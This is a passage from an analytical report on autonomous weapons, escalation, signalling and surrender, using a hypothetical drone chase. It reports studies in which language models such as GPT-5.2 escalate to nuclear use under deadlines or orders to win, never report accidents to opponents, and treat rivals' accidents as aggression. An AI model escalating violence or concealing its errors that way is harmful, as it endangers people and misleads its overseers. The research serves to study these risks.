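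Jensen and colleagues then added sentences to say that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five. So a description of desperate circumstances had a much smaller effect on its own than in a game where the model was losing and had run out of turns. The identity of the state mattered more, with nuclear answers at 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. (Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier set of 400 foreign-policy scenarios in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so this pattern isn't stable either.)

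GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, which makes it possible to compare one model across several designs:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 took the extreme course |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an opponent | Reached 450 or more in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns against an opponent | Reached 450 or more in 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One final move, an order to win, no retaliation | Launched in 100% of runs |
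| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no opponent | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

A single disposition to escalate cannot explain that range. The measures differ, and the settings may too (Touchent limited how much the models could reason), but the goal and the end of the game clearly matter a great deal.

Which model plays still affects escalation within any one game. Although Touchent told every model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, Opus never launched in English unless Alpha was losing. Most plausibly, objectives largely determine how much pressure there is to escalate, and training determines which models escalate under it. Payne thinks training with RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that an approaching defeat could overcome, but can't prove this without access to OpenAI's methods.

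League and Dawson propose an experiment that could settle much of the dispute. It would use one model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate it would need a few hundred runs.

### From national leaders to drones

None of these experiments put a language model in charge of a drone. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, questions whether such abstract games reveal much even about real crises between states, and a chase at sea resembles the games less than those crises do. The models in Payne's tournament wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 for each side's move. A drone that responds within half a second has no time to generate that much text.

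A's software also has a different origin from a language model's. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia contained a program trained to recognise objects, and Selmonaj and colleagues' simulated pilots learned from rewards. Neither was trained on Cold War strategy. If language models escalate because of their training text, we can learn almost nothing from these experiments about how A would treat B. If they escalate because of the objective they are given, the results apply fairly well to A, which also has an objective. The evidence from GPT-5.2 supports the second explanation, and so does the behaviour of Selmonaj and colleagues' commander, whose reward gave it little reason to leave a fight.

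The effect of deadlines may therefore be the most useful result for an engineer, because a pursuit usually has one. Suppose B is 10 km from the line and flying home at 100 km/h, with A 2.9 km behind at 120 km/h. B reaches the line after six minutes. A comes within range after five minutes and 42 seconds, which leaves it 18 seconds to fire. If A's 20-second wait for a veto starts when B comes into range, B gets away. If jamming has cut the link and A's lost-link behaviour permits firing, only A's response rule can stop it from firing, and a rule that counts an escape as a defeat strongly favours firing. Engineers who tested A only in long chases over open water might never see this, just as somebody who had watched GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it harmless. Payne likewise recommends testing language models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

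Much of the restraint the models showed would not help B. Claude never went beyond threatening cities, and GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. But everything A can do corresponds to the lower part of Payne's ladder, which includes border incursions and exchanges of fire, and the models moved freely in that range.

Rare choices also matter more for a patrol drone than for a president, because the drone has many more chances to make them. A state faces a nuclear crisis perhaps once in a generation. If A had 100 encounters a year and a 2% chance of firing wrongly in each, the chance of at least one wrongful shot within the year would be 87%.

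The findings about accidents are harder to apply to autonomous weapons. In Payne's game, a model could have told its opponent about an accident but never did. An engineer could remove that choice by programming A to broadcast a warning whenever it detects a fault. But A can't report a fault it doesn't detect, and B's software may not treat the warning as genuine.

Language models are more likely to be involved in this scenario as advisers on land. Jensen and colleagues expect them to shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even where people keep control of nuclear weapons. If A shot B down, a southern staff officer might ask a model how her government should respond. She would probably ask once, but in the benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option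 in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

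## Whether losing a machine escalates like losing a person

If A shot B down, the southern state would lose an aircraft, but nobody would die. Its ministers could protest, send a replacement and take no further action, which would be much harder if B had carried a crew. Using drones may therefore help keep a clash between machines from becoming a clash between states. But it may also make clashes between machines more common, because governments take more risks with machines and shoot at them more readily.

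### Restraint after the loss of a drone

*Wargame of Drones*, by the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), makes the fullest case that losing a drone is less likely to cause escalation than losing a person. Governments retaliate partly to prevent further attacks and protect their reputation, and partly out of anger. A lost drone is a small harm, so a small response seems enough, and few people are angry enough to want a risky reprisal. The government that lost the drone can also disown it more easily, because the other side has no body or prisoner to show.

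In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Real incidents like these differ in many ways besides the crew, so Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in a wargame where only the aircraft changed. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which played planning staff at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and the four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response.

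All three teams that lost aircrews recommended a military strike on Katunia, while none of the four drone teams did. Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike regardless of the aircraft, the probability that they were exactly the three that lost crews is 1 in 35.

The drone teams all responded to the loss. One moved its reconnaissance flights further from the border, another raised the alert level of US forces, and a third planned a show of force. The fourth wanted fighter jets to escort later drone missions and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. Its plan avoided escalation for the moment but would have put crews within range of the same missiles and made a mild response harder the next time.

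Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps an opponent who fires at a crewed aircraft has shown a willingness to kill, whether or not anybody dies. If so, a shot by A that narrowly missed a southern patrol boat might provoke a stronger response than one that destroyed B.

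All the players responded to a single loss, and no opposing team could exploit their restraint. The Predator was also an old model that one player called "mostly disposable". One officer said the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage. Lin-Greenberg expects patience to run out if losses mount, probably sooner in a state with few drones.

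The machine's purpose can matter too. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird discusses a possible war in the Baltics in which NATO might send drone swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad only to help expel an invading army. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Destroying an uncrewed radar there might escalate the war far more than shooting down a crewed patrol plane.

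### More clashes, each less dangerous

Lin-Greenberg accepts that the buffer has a drawback. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report of a talk he gave, describes it as moral hazard, because leaders who risk no lives are more willing to start a confrontation, so conflicts become more frequent, though generally less intense. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, similarly warns that armed drones can lower the political threshold for force by making it seem less risky. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country, and suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly because they improve a state's chances of success and reduce the economic cost.

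In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more inclined to shoot down a rival's drones when they thought retaliation was unlikely. So a mild response to losing a drone can keep that incident under control but encourage further attacks.

A crew gives an aircraft some protection against attack. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, recalls Glenn Snyder's comparison of troops stationed abroad to a "plate-glass window" that an attacker has to break. The United States sent a brigade to West Berlin in 1961 for this purpose. The Soviet Union knew that the United States could hardly ignore an attack that killed those soldiers. A drone can't deter an attack this way if everyone expects its owner to accept the loss.

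Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes serious conflict less likely depends on how many extra clashes it causes. Suppose a clash over disputed territory has a 10% chance of leading to serious conflict if it kills a crew, and a 1% chance if it only destroys a drone. Suppose also that crewed aircraft would clash once a year. If drones raise this to five clashes, the annual risk falls from 10% to about 5%. With 11 clashes the risk is slightly above 10%, and with 30 it reaches 26%.

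This assumes that the thirtieth loss provokes ministers no more than the first. If the first loss instead has a 1% chance of causing serious conflict, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each further loss, losing four drones is about as dangerous as having one crew killed. Nobody has measured the real values, and games that end after one response to one loss can't supply them.

### Wargames with autonomous forces

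A wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, involved several losses in a row. A December 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the game move by move. In it, China faced the United States and its allies, mainly Japan, and both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems.

Early in the game, the United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched. Its AI system then had one destroyer blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the American side and failed. China turned to submarine warfare and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. The losses included an uncrewed cargo ship.

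When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.

According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives speed much less prominence and attributes the escalation partly to the machines' obscure reasoning and partly to the low psychological barrier to attacking something with nobody aboard. In that account, the turning point came when the allied side chose to sink the submarine in response to the loss of machines. For this move at least, the game therefore seems to be better evidence for moral hazard than for a flash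 war.

It also shows how the buffer can fail when only one side has it. The allies had lost only machines, but their target in return had a crew. RAND concludes that escalation is least likely if people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely if machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The allies were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China, which largely determined when the conflict escalated. A navy that drew only this lesson from the game might give its machines more freedom. (It was one game, and other players might have played it differently.)

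If the northern state sent A to confront a crewed southern patrol boat, it would create the more dangerous combination. Software would decide whether to fire, and only southern sailors would be at risk.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an experiment on how people treat an opponent that uses AI. CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security for two exercises in early 2023. They played a nuclear power defending an ally against a nuclear rival, whose scripted moves escalated from a crisis to limited strikes and then to a widespread conventional attack. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had integrated AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that the rival had AI.

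This made no statistically significant difference to what kinds of response the players chose in the crisis, how forcefully they responded, which parts of the rival's military network they targeted, or how they judged the risk of nuclear escalation. But after the widespread attack, the group that knew less chose stronger conventional strikes. Some of its members argued for escalating to de-escalate.

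CSIS's conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" is too strong. With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people made every decision on the players' side. The one significant result is also weak evidence, because it was one of at least six comparisons. If six independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. If the result is real, it is worrying for the disputed strip, where the southern navy doesn't know A's response rule and might strike harder because of that. The games are weak evidence about the buffer, though, because the rival's first strikes had already killed four of the players' military advisers.

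### Incidents between states

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Donald Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night but called off the attack, and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump wrote on Twitter that a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The World (2022), an American news programme, concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

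This is good evidence for a buffer, but the buffer nearly failed. No drone team in Lin-Greenberg's games even proposed a strike, whereas the real government had one ready. The deaths Trump cited would have been Iranian, and some of Lin-Greenberg's players also rejected a strike because it might kill Katunians. If Iran had defended those sites with machines alone, this reason for restraint would have disappeared. Replacing people on both sides might therefore make retaliation easier as well as less necessary.

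Iran may also have fired because the aircraft was a drone. An Iranian commander said afterwards that an American plane with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. He had an interest in presenting Iran as restrained, but he and Trump both indicated that a crew would have made a difference.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, they dumped fuel on it before one hit its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released video from the drone and continued its surveillance flights. The absence of a crew surely made this limited response easier, and so did the uncertainty about whether the pilot had meant to hit the drone. Only the Russian pilots were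 in physical danger, and if one had died in the collision, Russia would have had to decide how to respond to a death even though the United States had lost only a drone.

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and NATO strengthened its air defences in the east. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, while the Polish government rejected the claim that so many drones had strayed. Nobody died, and many of the drones seem to have been cheap decoys without warheads. Because Poland could shoot them down without killing any Russians, Russia did not have to respond to the loss. But if the flight was a deliberate test of NATO's defences, it was also an example of moral hazard, because Russia would have taken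 a far greater risk by sending 20 crewed aircraft.

It is hard to tell how much of the restraint in these cases came from the lack of a crew, because governments also hold back after losing people. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. The restraint might also reflect low stakes, if governments send drones on less important missions. Lin-Greenberg replies that China uses drones over contested parts of the East and South China Seas, and that the United States has sent them to the Baltics.

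### When nobody chose the shot

People made the decisive moves in 2019 and 2023. The drones over Poland mostly flew along programmed routes, so somebody had at least planned their flights, even if nobody meant them to cross the border. If A fired on its own, the northern government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the attack, which might make it easier for the southern government to let the matter drop. But a government that had ordered the attack would make the same claim, and in Payne's nuclear wargame the models treated each other's accidents as aggression.

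The closest precedent is from the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. This nearly led to US strikes on the island's air defences. President Kennedy was willing to overlook one such act, but he said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if anyone fired on more of its planes. A commander can reprimand an officer and give him new orders, but a fault in A's software would affect every drone that runs it, and a second shot could follow before anybody found the cause. If two such accidents happened in a week, the southern navy would probably conclude that they were deliberate.

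The northern government may not know what happened. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites research by Jonathan Panter on how major errors can go undetected when machines take over people's work. If A mistook a flock of birds for an incoming missile and fired at B, its log might record justified self-defence. The northern government would then deny in good faith that A had fired first, and the southern government would have data from B that made the denial look like a lie.

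The buffer also depends on an attitude that isn't built into a machine by default. Lin-Greenberg's players wrote off the Predator because they thought a machine wasn't worth a war. A will write off another northern drone only if its engineers have programmed it to. Otherwise, it may respond by firing at the nearest southern vessel, whether or not there are sailors aboard. Engineers could forbid A to fire at anything that might carry people, which would help keep the fight between machines, but the southern navy could exploit this by putting a sailor on every boat.

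Restraint by ministers may also have little effect on the machines still in the strip. Laird warns that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat an opponent's reduced activity as a chance to attack. If the southern ministers accept the loss of B and order their other drones to hold back, the northern drones might advance and shoot down three more. The ministers would then have four losses to accept instead of one. They might also have too few drones left to watch the strip, and the obvious replacement is a patrol plane with a crew.

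## Signals between machines, and surrender

If the southern ministers order their drones to hold back, the order reduces the violence only if the northern drones can recognise the restraint. A signal is anything one side does to change what the other side believes about it. Restraint is hard to recognise because a side preparing an attack also has good reason to make its drones look harmless.

### What makes a message believable

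Suppose B has turned round and broadcasts "I am leaving". The broadcast costs nothing, so a drone that means to circle back and attack can send the same words. Such a message is cheap talk, and A learns nothing from it. (Cheap talk works well between drones that want the same thing. If both only want to avoid a collision, neither gains by lying about which way it will turn.)

A costly signal is a message that is believable because sending it falsely would cost the sender more than the deception would gain. Suppose B can back up its words by dropping its munitions into the sea. An honest B loses only the price of the munitions, while a deceiver loses what it needs for the attack:

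| | Honest B | Deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if A stops the chase | 5 | 8 |
| Cost of dropping the munitions | 2 | 9 |
| Result of dropping them | 3 | −1 |

Only the honest drone drops its munitions, so A can rely on that signal. For this to work, the honest drone must lose less than 5 by dropping them, and the deceiver must lose more than 8. If both kinds of drone lost 4, both would drop their munitions, and if both lost 9, neither would.

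Whether B should disarm also depends on how likely it thinks A is to respond. If B puts the chance that A will notice the splash and break off at r, an honest B gains 5r − 2 on average by dropping its munitions, so it should keep them unless r is above 40%. The signal also rules out only deceptive drones that need their munitions. A drone sent to photograph a radar station would lose 2 and gain 8, so it would still benefit from disarming.

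A doesn't need to rely on B's signals for anything it can measure itself. If B is 5 km from a northern radar ship and its weapon has a range of 1 km, B needs at least 2.4 minutes at 100 km/h to threaten the ship, whatever it is programmed to do. A can also check whether B's weapon rail is empty if its camera can see the rail, but an empty rail shows that B is unarmed only if B has no second weapon inside.

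Dropping the munitions is therefore more than a message, because B has nothing left to fire if it changes its mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term "foreclosure guarantees" for acts that make what the other side fears difficult or impossible. The paper is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but two of the problems it describes also apply to drones. First, a promise has to survive a shift in power. B may promise to leave while A is close behind it, but the temptation to attack is greatest once A has turned back. Second, intentions change. In a government this may take a change of personnel, whereas a new order can change a drone's intentions in a second, though it can't bring back munitions that are already on the seabed.

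Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance need not be complete. The crewed patrol boat in the earlier example should fire once the chance of an attack exceeds 25%. Suppose its crew puts that chance at 40%, then sees a signal that 90% of harmless drones send and 30% of attackers fake. In 100 encounters, 54 harmless drones and 12 attackers would send it, so the chance of an attack falls to 18%. That is below the 25% threshold, so the crew should hold its fire.

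### Sunk costs and tied hands

According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to show how a state can make its commitments believable by tying its own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to signal. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which they suffer later if they fail to follow through, for example when voters punish a broken promise. Or they can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a mobilisation.

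B sinks a cost when it drops its munitions. The southern government ties its hands if it announces publicly that its drones will never fire first in the strip. Many military moves do both at once, which makes them harder to interpret. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) observes that a mobilisation costs money whatever happens but also makes victory more likely if war comes. In its model, a state can profitably bluff by mobilising. If the south sends four more armed drones to the strip to show that it is serious, the north sees both a message and a preparation for battle.

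Patell and Guest use a longer list of costs, which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also drew on in their 2023 work on costly signals about AI. It adds instalment costs, which the sender keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can recover later. The southern navy would incur an instalment cost if it let northern observers into its drone base every month. It would incur a reducible cost if it left a deposit with a neutral state, which returned the money in stages as long as the navy's drones behaved as promised. Both kinds of cost suit signals between governments better than signals between drones, because a chase is over in minutes.

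### What a machine could read

Navies already signal with warning shots, shadowing, radar locks and changes of course, but these signals rely on a person to interpret them. A warning shot works because a sailor who hears it realises the gunner could have hit and wonders why he didn't. B's sensors register a flash and a shell passing 200 metres away, which could equally be a deliberate miss or a bad shot. When a frigate shadows an intruder for hours, the intruder's captain understands somebody is watching, and both navies get time to telephone. B's software registers a constant distance, which an attacker waiting for orders could equally keep. A turn for home may begin just like a turn towards a better firing position.

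Speed makes this worse, because when machines make ten responses in five seconds, a sailor has no time to ask why the gunner missed. CSIS mentions the worry that fast autonomous weapons could undermine signalling in a crisis, but adds that researchers have done little to explore such claims.

Engineers could design signals for machines instead. Both sides would first need to give a signal the same meaning, which should be something A can check. "I am leaving" is too vague, but A can compare "I will fly south at 90 km/h or more until I have crossed your line" with its radar picture every second. If the definition also allows for gusts of wind, say a deviation of ten degrees for up to 15 seconds, A won't treat a small error as treachery.

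A also needs to know who sent the message. B can sign it with a secret digital key, and A can check the signature with a matching public key that the southern navy has published. A can first send a random number that B has to include in its reply, which stops anyone from replaying a recorded message. These checks prove only that the sender holds a southern key, not that the message is true. Public signals can differ from private actions, as they could in Payne's wargame.

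A signature does give the southern government a slight reason to keep its word. If B signs "I am leaving" and then attacks, the northern government can publish the message, and anyone can verify that a southern drone sent it. The southern government is then exposed to audience costs (political penalties for breaking its word), which it would not face for an unsigned message. But the north could also recover B from the sea and extract the key, so each drone would need its own key, which the southern navy could cancel after a loss.

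Jamming is harder to deal with. Suppose 90 of every 100 drones that cross the line are harmless and all 90 signal that they are harmless, while the ten attackers stay silent. If jamming blocks a fifth of the messages, A receives messages from 72 harmless drones. The silent group would contain 18 harmless drones and ten attackers, so a rule that treated silent drones as hostile would be wrong almost two times out of three. A second channel would help, such as a flashing lamp that A's camera can read at short range. The north's own jamming can also block a message that the north wants to receive.

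Finally, A has to act on the signal, or an honest B will have thrown away its munitions for nothing. Signing and checking messages is routine engineering, but a navy may be reluctant to let an opponent's message restrain its own weapon. It could start cautiously, by having A drop back to 3 km and keep tracking. If B then turned and flew straight at A, the two would take 33 seconds to come within range of each other, so the northern operator would still have her 20 seconds to veto a shot.

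### Commitments that a machine carries out

Automation might also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that adversaries may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war, because carrying out the threat would be ruinous. A computer does not take ruin into account unless somebody programs it to. Delegating the decision to a computer therefore resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

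The closest real example is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which left the last step to a person. Once someone had activated it, it monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument on British respondents. They had circulated an earlier version of the work as *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some respondents read that President Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that a computer would launch automatically.

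In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12 percentage points higher than the other participants did. About 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11% of the others. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people and milder wording, the automated threat was again more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

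The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, gave a different result. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but their support for crossing the line was nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate, or would find it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Each politician read both versions, so the contrast may have influenced some answers.

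These results are moderate evidence that automation can strengthen a threat. But every respondent read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the Russian order. Over the strip, the southern navy can't confirm what A's software will do. It might have little reason to believe an announcement that northern drones fire automatically, since the north could make one whether or not it was true. The experiments also covered only nuclear weapons, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional ones to future research.

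A threat that nobody can withdraw is dangerous when something goes wrong. The public expected more accidents from the automated system, by 13 points in the first experiment, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear could itself make the target back down. But fear can't prevent accidental crossings. Suppose southern drones cross the northern line 20 times a year, 16 times on orders and four times because of faulty navigation. An automatic threat that deters three quarters of the deliberate crossings leaves four of them, plus all four accidental ones, so half of A's shots would hit drones that had strayed. If the threat deterred every deliberate crossing, A would hit only stray drones, which an operator who still controlled the decision to fire could let go.

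*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safer use of commitment. In its model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows whether it would fight. The defender commits to a rule about which signal it will send in each case, rather than to fighting. It makes this commitment, by law or through an automated system, before it learns how much it will care in a future crisis.

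Suppose the north is the defender. With the values in one of Sawada and colleagues' examples, the strip is worth 0.8 to a north that would not fight for it, and 40% of challengers stay away if they are sure that the north will fight. Looking resolved is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to a bluffing north. Without a fixed rule, a north that would fight has to send a signal that lowers its payoff by 0.32, perhaps by running extra patrols, so that a bluffer won't copy it. With a fixed rule, a north that would not fight can't send the signal at all, so a north that would fight can use the visible action that lowers its payoff least, by 0.1 in the example.

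The north can spend even less if the rule's meaning is reversed. Suppose the north is resolved, meaning it would fight, in 70% of crises. If it spends 0.32 each time it is resolved, it spends an average of 0.22 per crisis. If it spends 0.1 each time, the average is 0.07. If the rule instead requires it to spend 0.1 when it is not resolved, doing nothing signals resolve and the average falls to 0.03.

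This kind of commitment makes war no more likely than ordinary sunk costs do. Tied hands can make war more likely in two ways. A strong audience cost may lock a state into fighting for something it would rather give up. A weak one allows bluffing, so challengers test the defender and sometimes find one that fights.

The proposal looks promising for laws, which an opponent can read. It is much harder to apply to drones, because the challenger has to know the rule and trust that nobody will override it. Sawada and colleagues leave cases where the defender can intervene in its algorithm to future research, but those cases are the norm when a navy can rewrite the software in minutes. The reversed rule is also poorly suited to machines that break, because if silence means "I will fight", the challenger will mistake a transmitter failure for a threat.

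A navy that wants to automate commitments would do better to start with promises before threats. If A's engineers lock in a promise never to fire at a drone that is flying home, and a deceiver exploits it, the north may lose A, a harm of 1 in the earlier example. If they lock in a threat and A carries it out against a stray, the north has caused an incident, a harm of 20. As before, the comparison changes if A is guarding a crewed ship.

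### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender is the signal with the strongest legal backing. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The protection lasts only as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape, so a soldier who retreats to his own lines has not surrendered and remains a lawful target. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, points out that attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected.

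The law doesn't prescribe how to surrender. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), written for the Geneva security institute DCAF, describes what soldiers do in practice. Most lay down their weapons and raise their hands. A tank commander might point the gun away and have the crew climb out. A white flag traditionally means only a wish to talk. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, three British soldiers died when they went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. One group of Argentinians may have been giving up while another wasn't.

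People misread surrender too, but a machine faces extra problems. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that seeing a soldier is much easier than seeing that he has dropped his rifle and left cover, and that even seeing this is not enough to recognise surrender. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, and to make this so plain to them that overlooking it would be unreasonable. A drone would have to recognise these intentions from gestures that vary between countries and types of unit. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015, as drones that pick out their own targets show, which weakens Sparrow's point about seeing much more than his point about intentions.

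A false surrender is a standard case of perfidy, the abuse of the enemy's respect for the laws of war. Sparrow warns that if drones like B spared anyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it had gone. The trick would work on every drone with the same software. Jasutis and colleagues report that after Iraqis feigned surrender and killed US Marines in at least two ambushes in 2003, American troops became far more likely to shoot soldiers who didn't follow the expected procedure.

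The roboticist Ronald Arkin would accept a machine that recognises surrender as well as soldiers actually do. Sparrow sets out two stricter standards: the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or near perfection. Arkin's standard may not be very high. In the Malmedy massacre of December 1944, for instance, German soldiers shot American prisoners who had panicked and run. A machine with a lower average error rate than soldiers could also still fail systematically. Soldiers who miss one surrender in ten do so for many different reasons, but a drone that misses only one in 20 might miss every man who is too badly wounded to raise both hands.

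Sparrow considers four ways round the problem and thinks that none is likely to succeed entirely:

- A person could approve each attack, but this requires a working link and enough time.
- The weapon could attack only uncrewed targets, units that are firing, or the enemy's weapons.
- Every unit could carry a "surrender beacon" that machines can detect.
- Armies could confine autonomous weapons to settings where the problem rarely arises.

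Sparrow objects to the rule of attacking only units that are firing because enemy troops would stop firing whenever such a weapon came near, which would be legal and would make the weapon much less useful in battle. The rule is better suited to a patrol over the disputed strip, where the northern government more or less wants troops to stop firing when the weapon approaches.

A beacon would have the same weaknesses as B's signed message. A soldier whose beacon is broken can also still surrender by raising his hands, so the lack of a beacon signal could never make it lawful for a drone to shoot.

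Sparrow sees less of a problem if an autonomous weapon strikes soon after launch, because the person who launches it can be responsible for checking whether the target has surrendered. He therefore doesn't conclude that all such weapons are unusable. But his argument is weaker for weapons that search by themselves for longer, such as A, which patrols for hours.

A machine that recognises surrender may still be unable to take prisoners. Under the US military's manual on the law of war, those who surrender are protected only if it is feasible for the other side to accept. Sparrow notes that on a similar view, nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon at all. Jasutis and colleagues reject the condition because Article 41 doesn't contain it. They quote a Harvard University manual on air warfare, under which a unit that can't escort its prisoners must release them unharmed. This seems the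 better rule for drones, but Sparrow points out that soldiers left alone after surrendering to a machine may lawfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time, which could make every such surrender look like a trick.

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to machines, though people were involved. Under a project called "I Want to Live", Ukrainian drones with loudspeakers fly over Russian positions and play recorded invitations to surrender in Russian and Ukrainian. According to Jasutis and colleagues, soldiers who accept must contact a hotline, whose staff take their details and pass them to special military units.

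In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said that it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, the surviving Russian soldiers surrendered as another robot carrying explosives approached, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade had an interest in publicising its success, but the account is plausible. It shows that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a machine can lead them away, but people were watching through the cameras, so it isn't evidence that software can recognise surrender. When a V2U has no communications link, no operator can see whether soldiers have raised their hands.

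### A machine with nobody aboard

Article 41 protects persons, so B can't surrender in the legal sense. Sparrow presumes there is also no moral duty to spare a "surrendered" machine unless human lives are directly at stake. The meaning of surrender for B has to come from what both navies gain by it.

B could at least make the gestures of surrender. Jasutis and colleagues say that aircrews have no accepted procedure for surrendering in flight, but suggest that a crew might announce it by radio, jettison its weapons and lower the landing gear. A drone can do all of this, and B could then land on the water, switch off its engine and wait for a northern boat.

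Whether B should surrender depends on its yield value. Winning is still worth 10 to B, and being shot down is worth 0. B is cornered if it expects A to fire on it after it has landed. Capture could be even worse for the southern navy than destruction, because the north might read B's computer, as investigators did after the Zaporizhzhia strike. If handing B's software to the north makes surrender worth −2, B should fight even if it is certain to lose.

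The southern engineers could have B erase its memory before it lands, which might raise the value of surrender to 1 and the threshold for fighting to 10%. If the north also promised to return captured drones, the value might rise to 4 and the threshold to 40%. The north would give up some intelligence, but it would get an intruder out of the air without an exchange of fire. Erasing all of B's memory could destroy the only record of who fired first, so it would be better to erase the software and keep the log.

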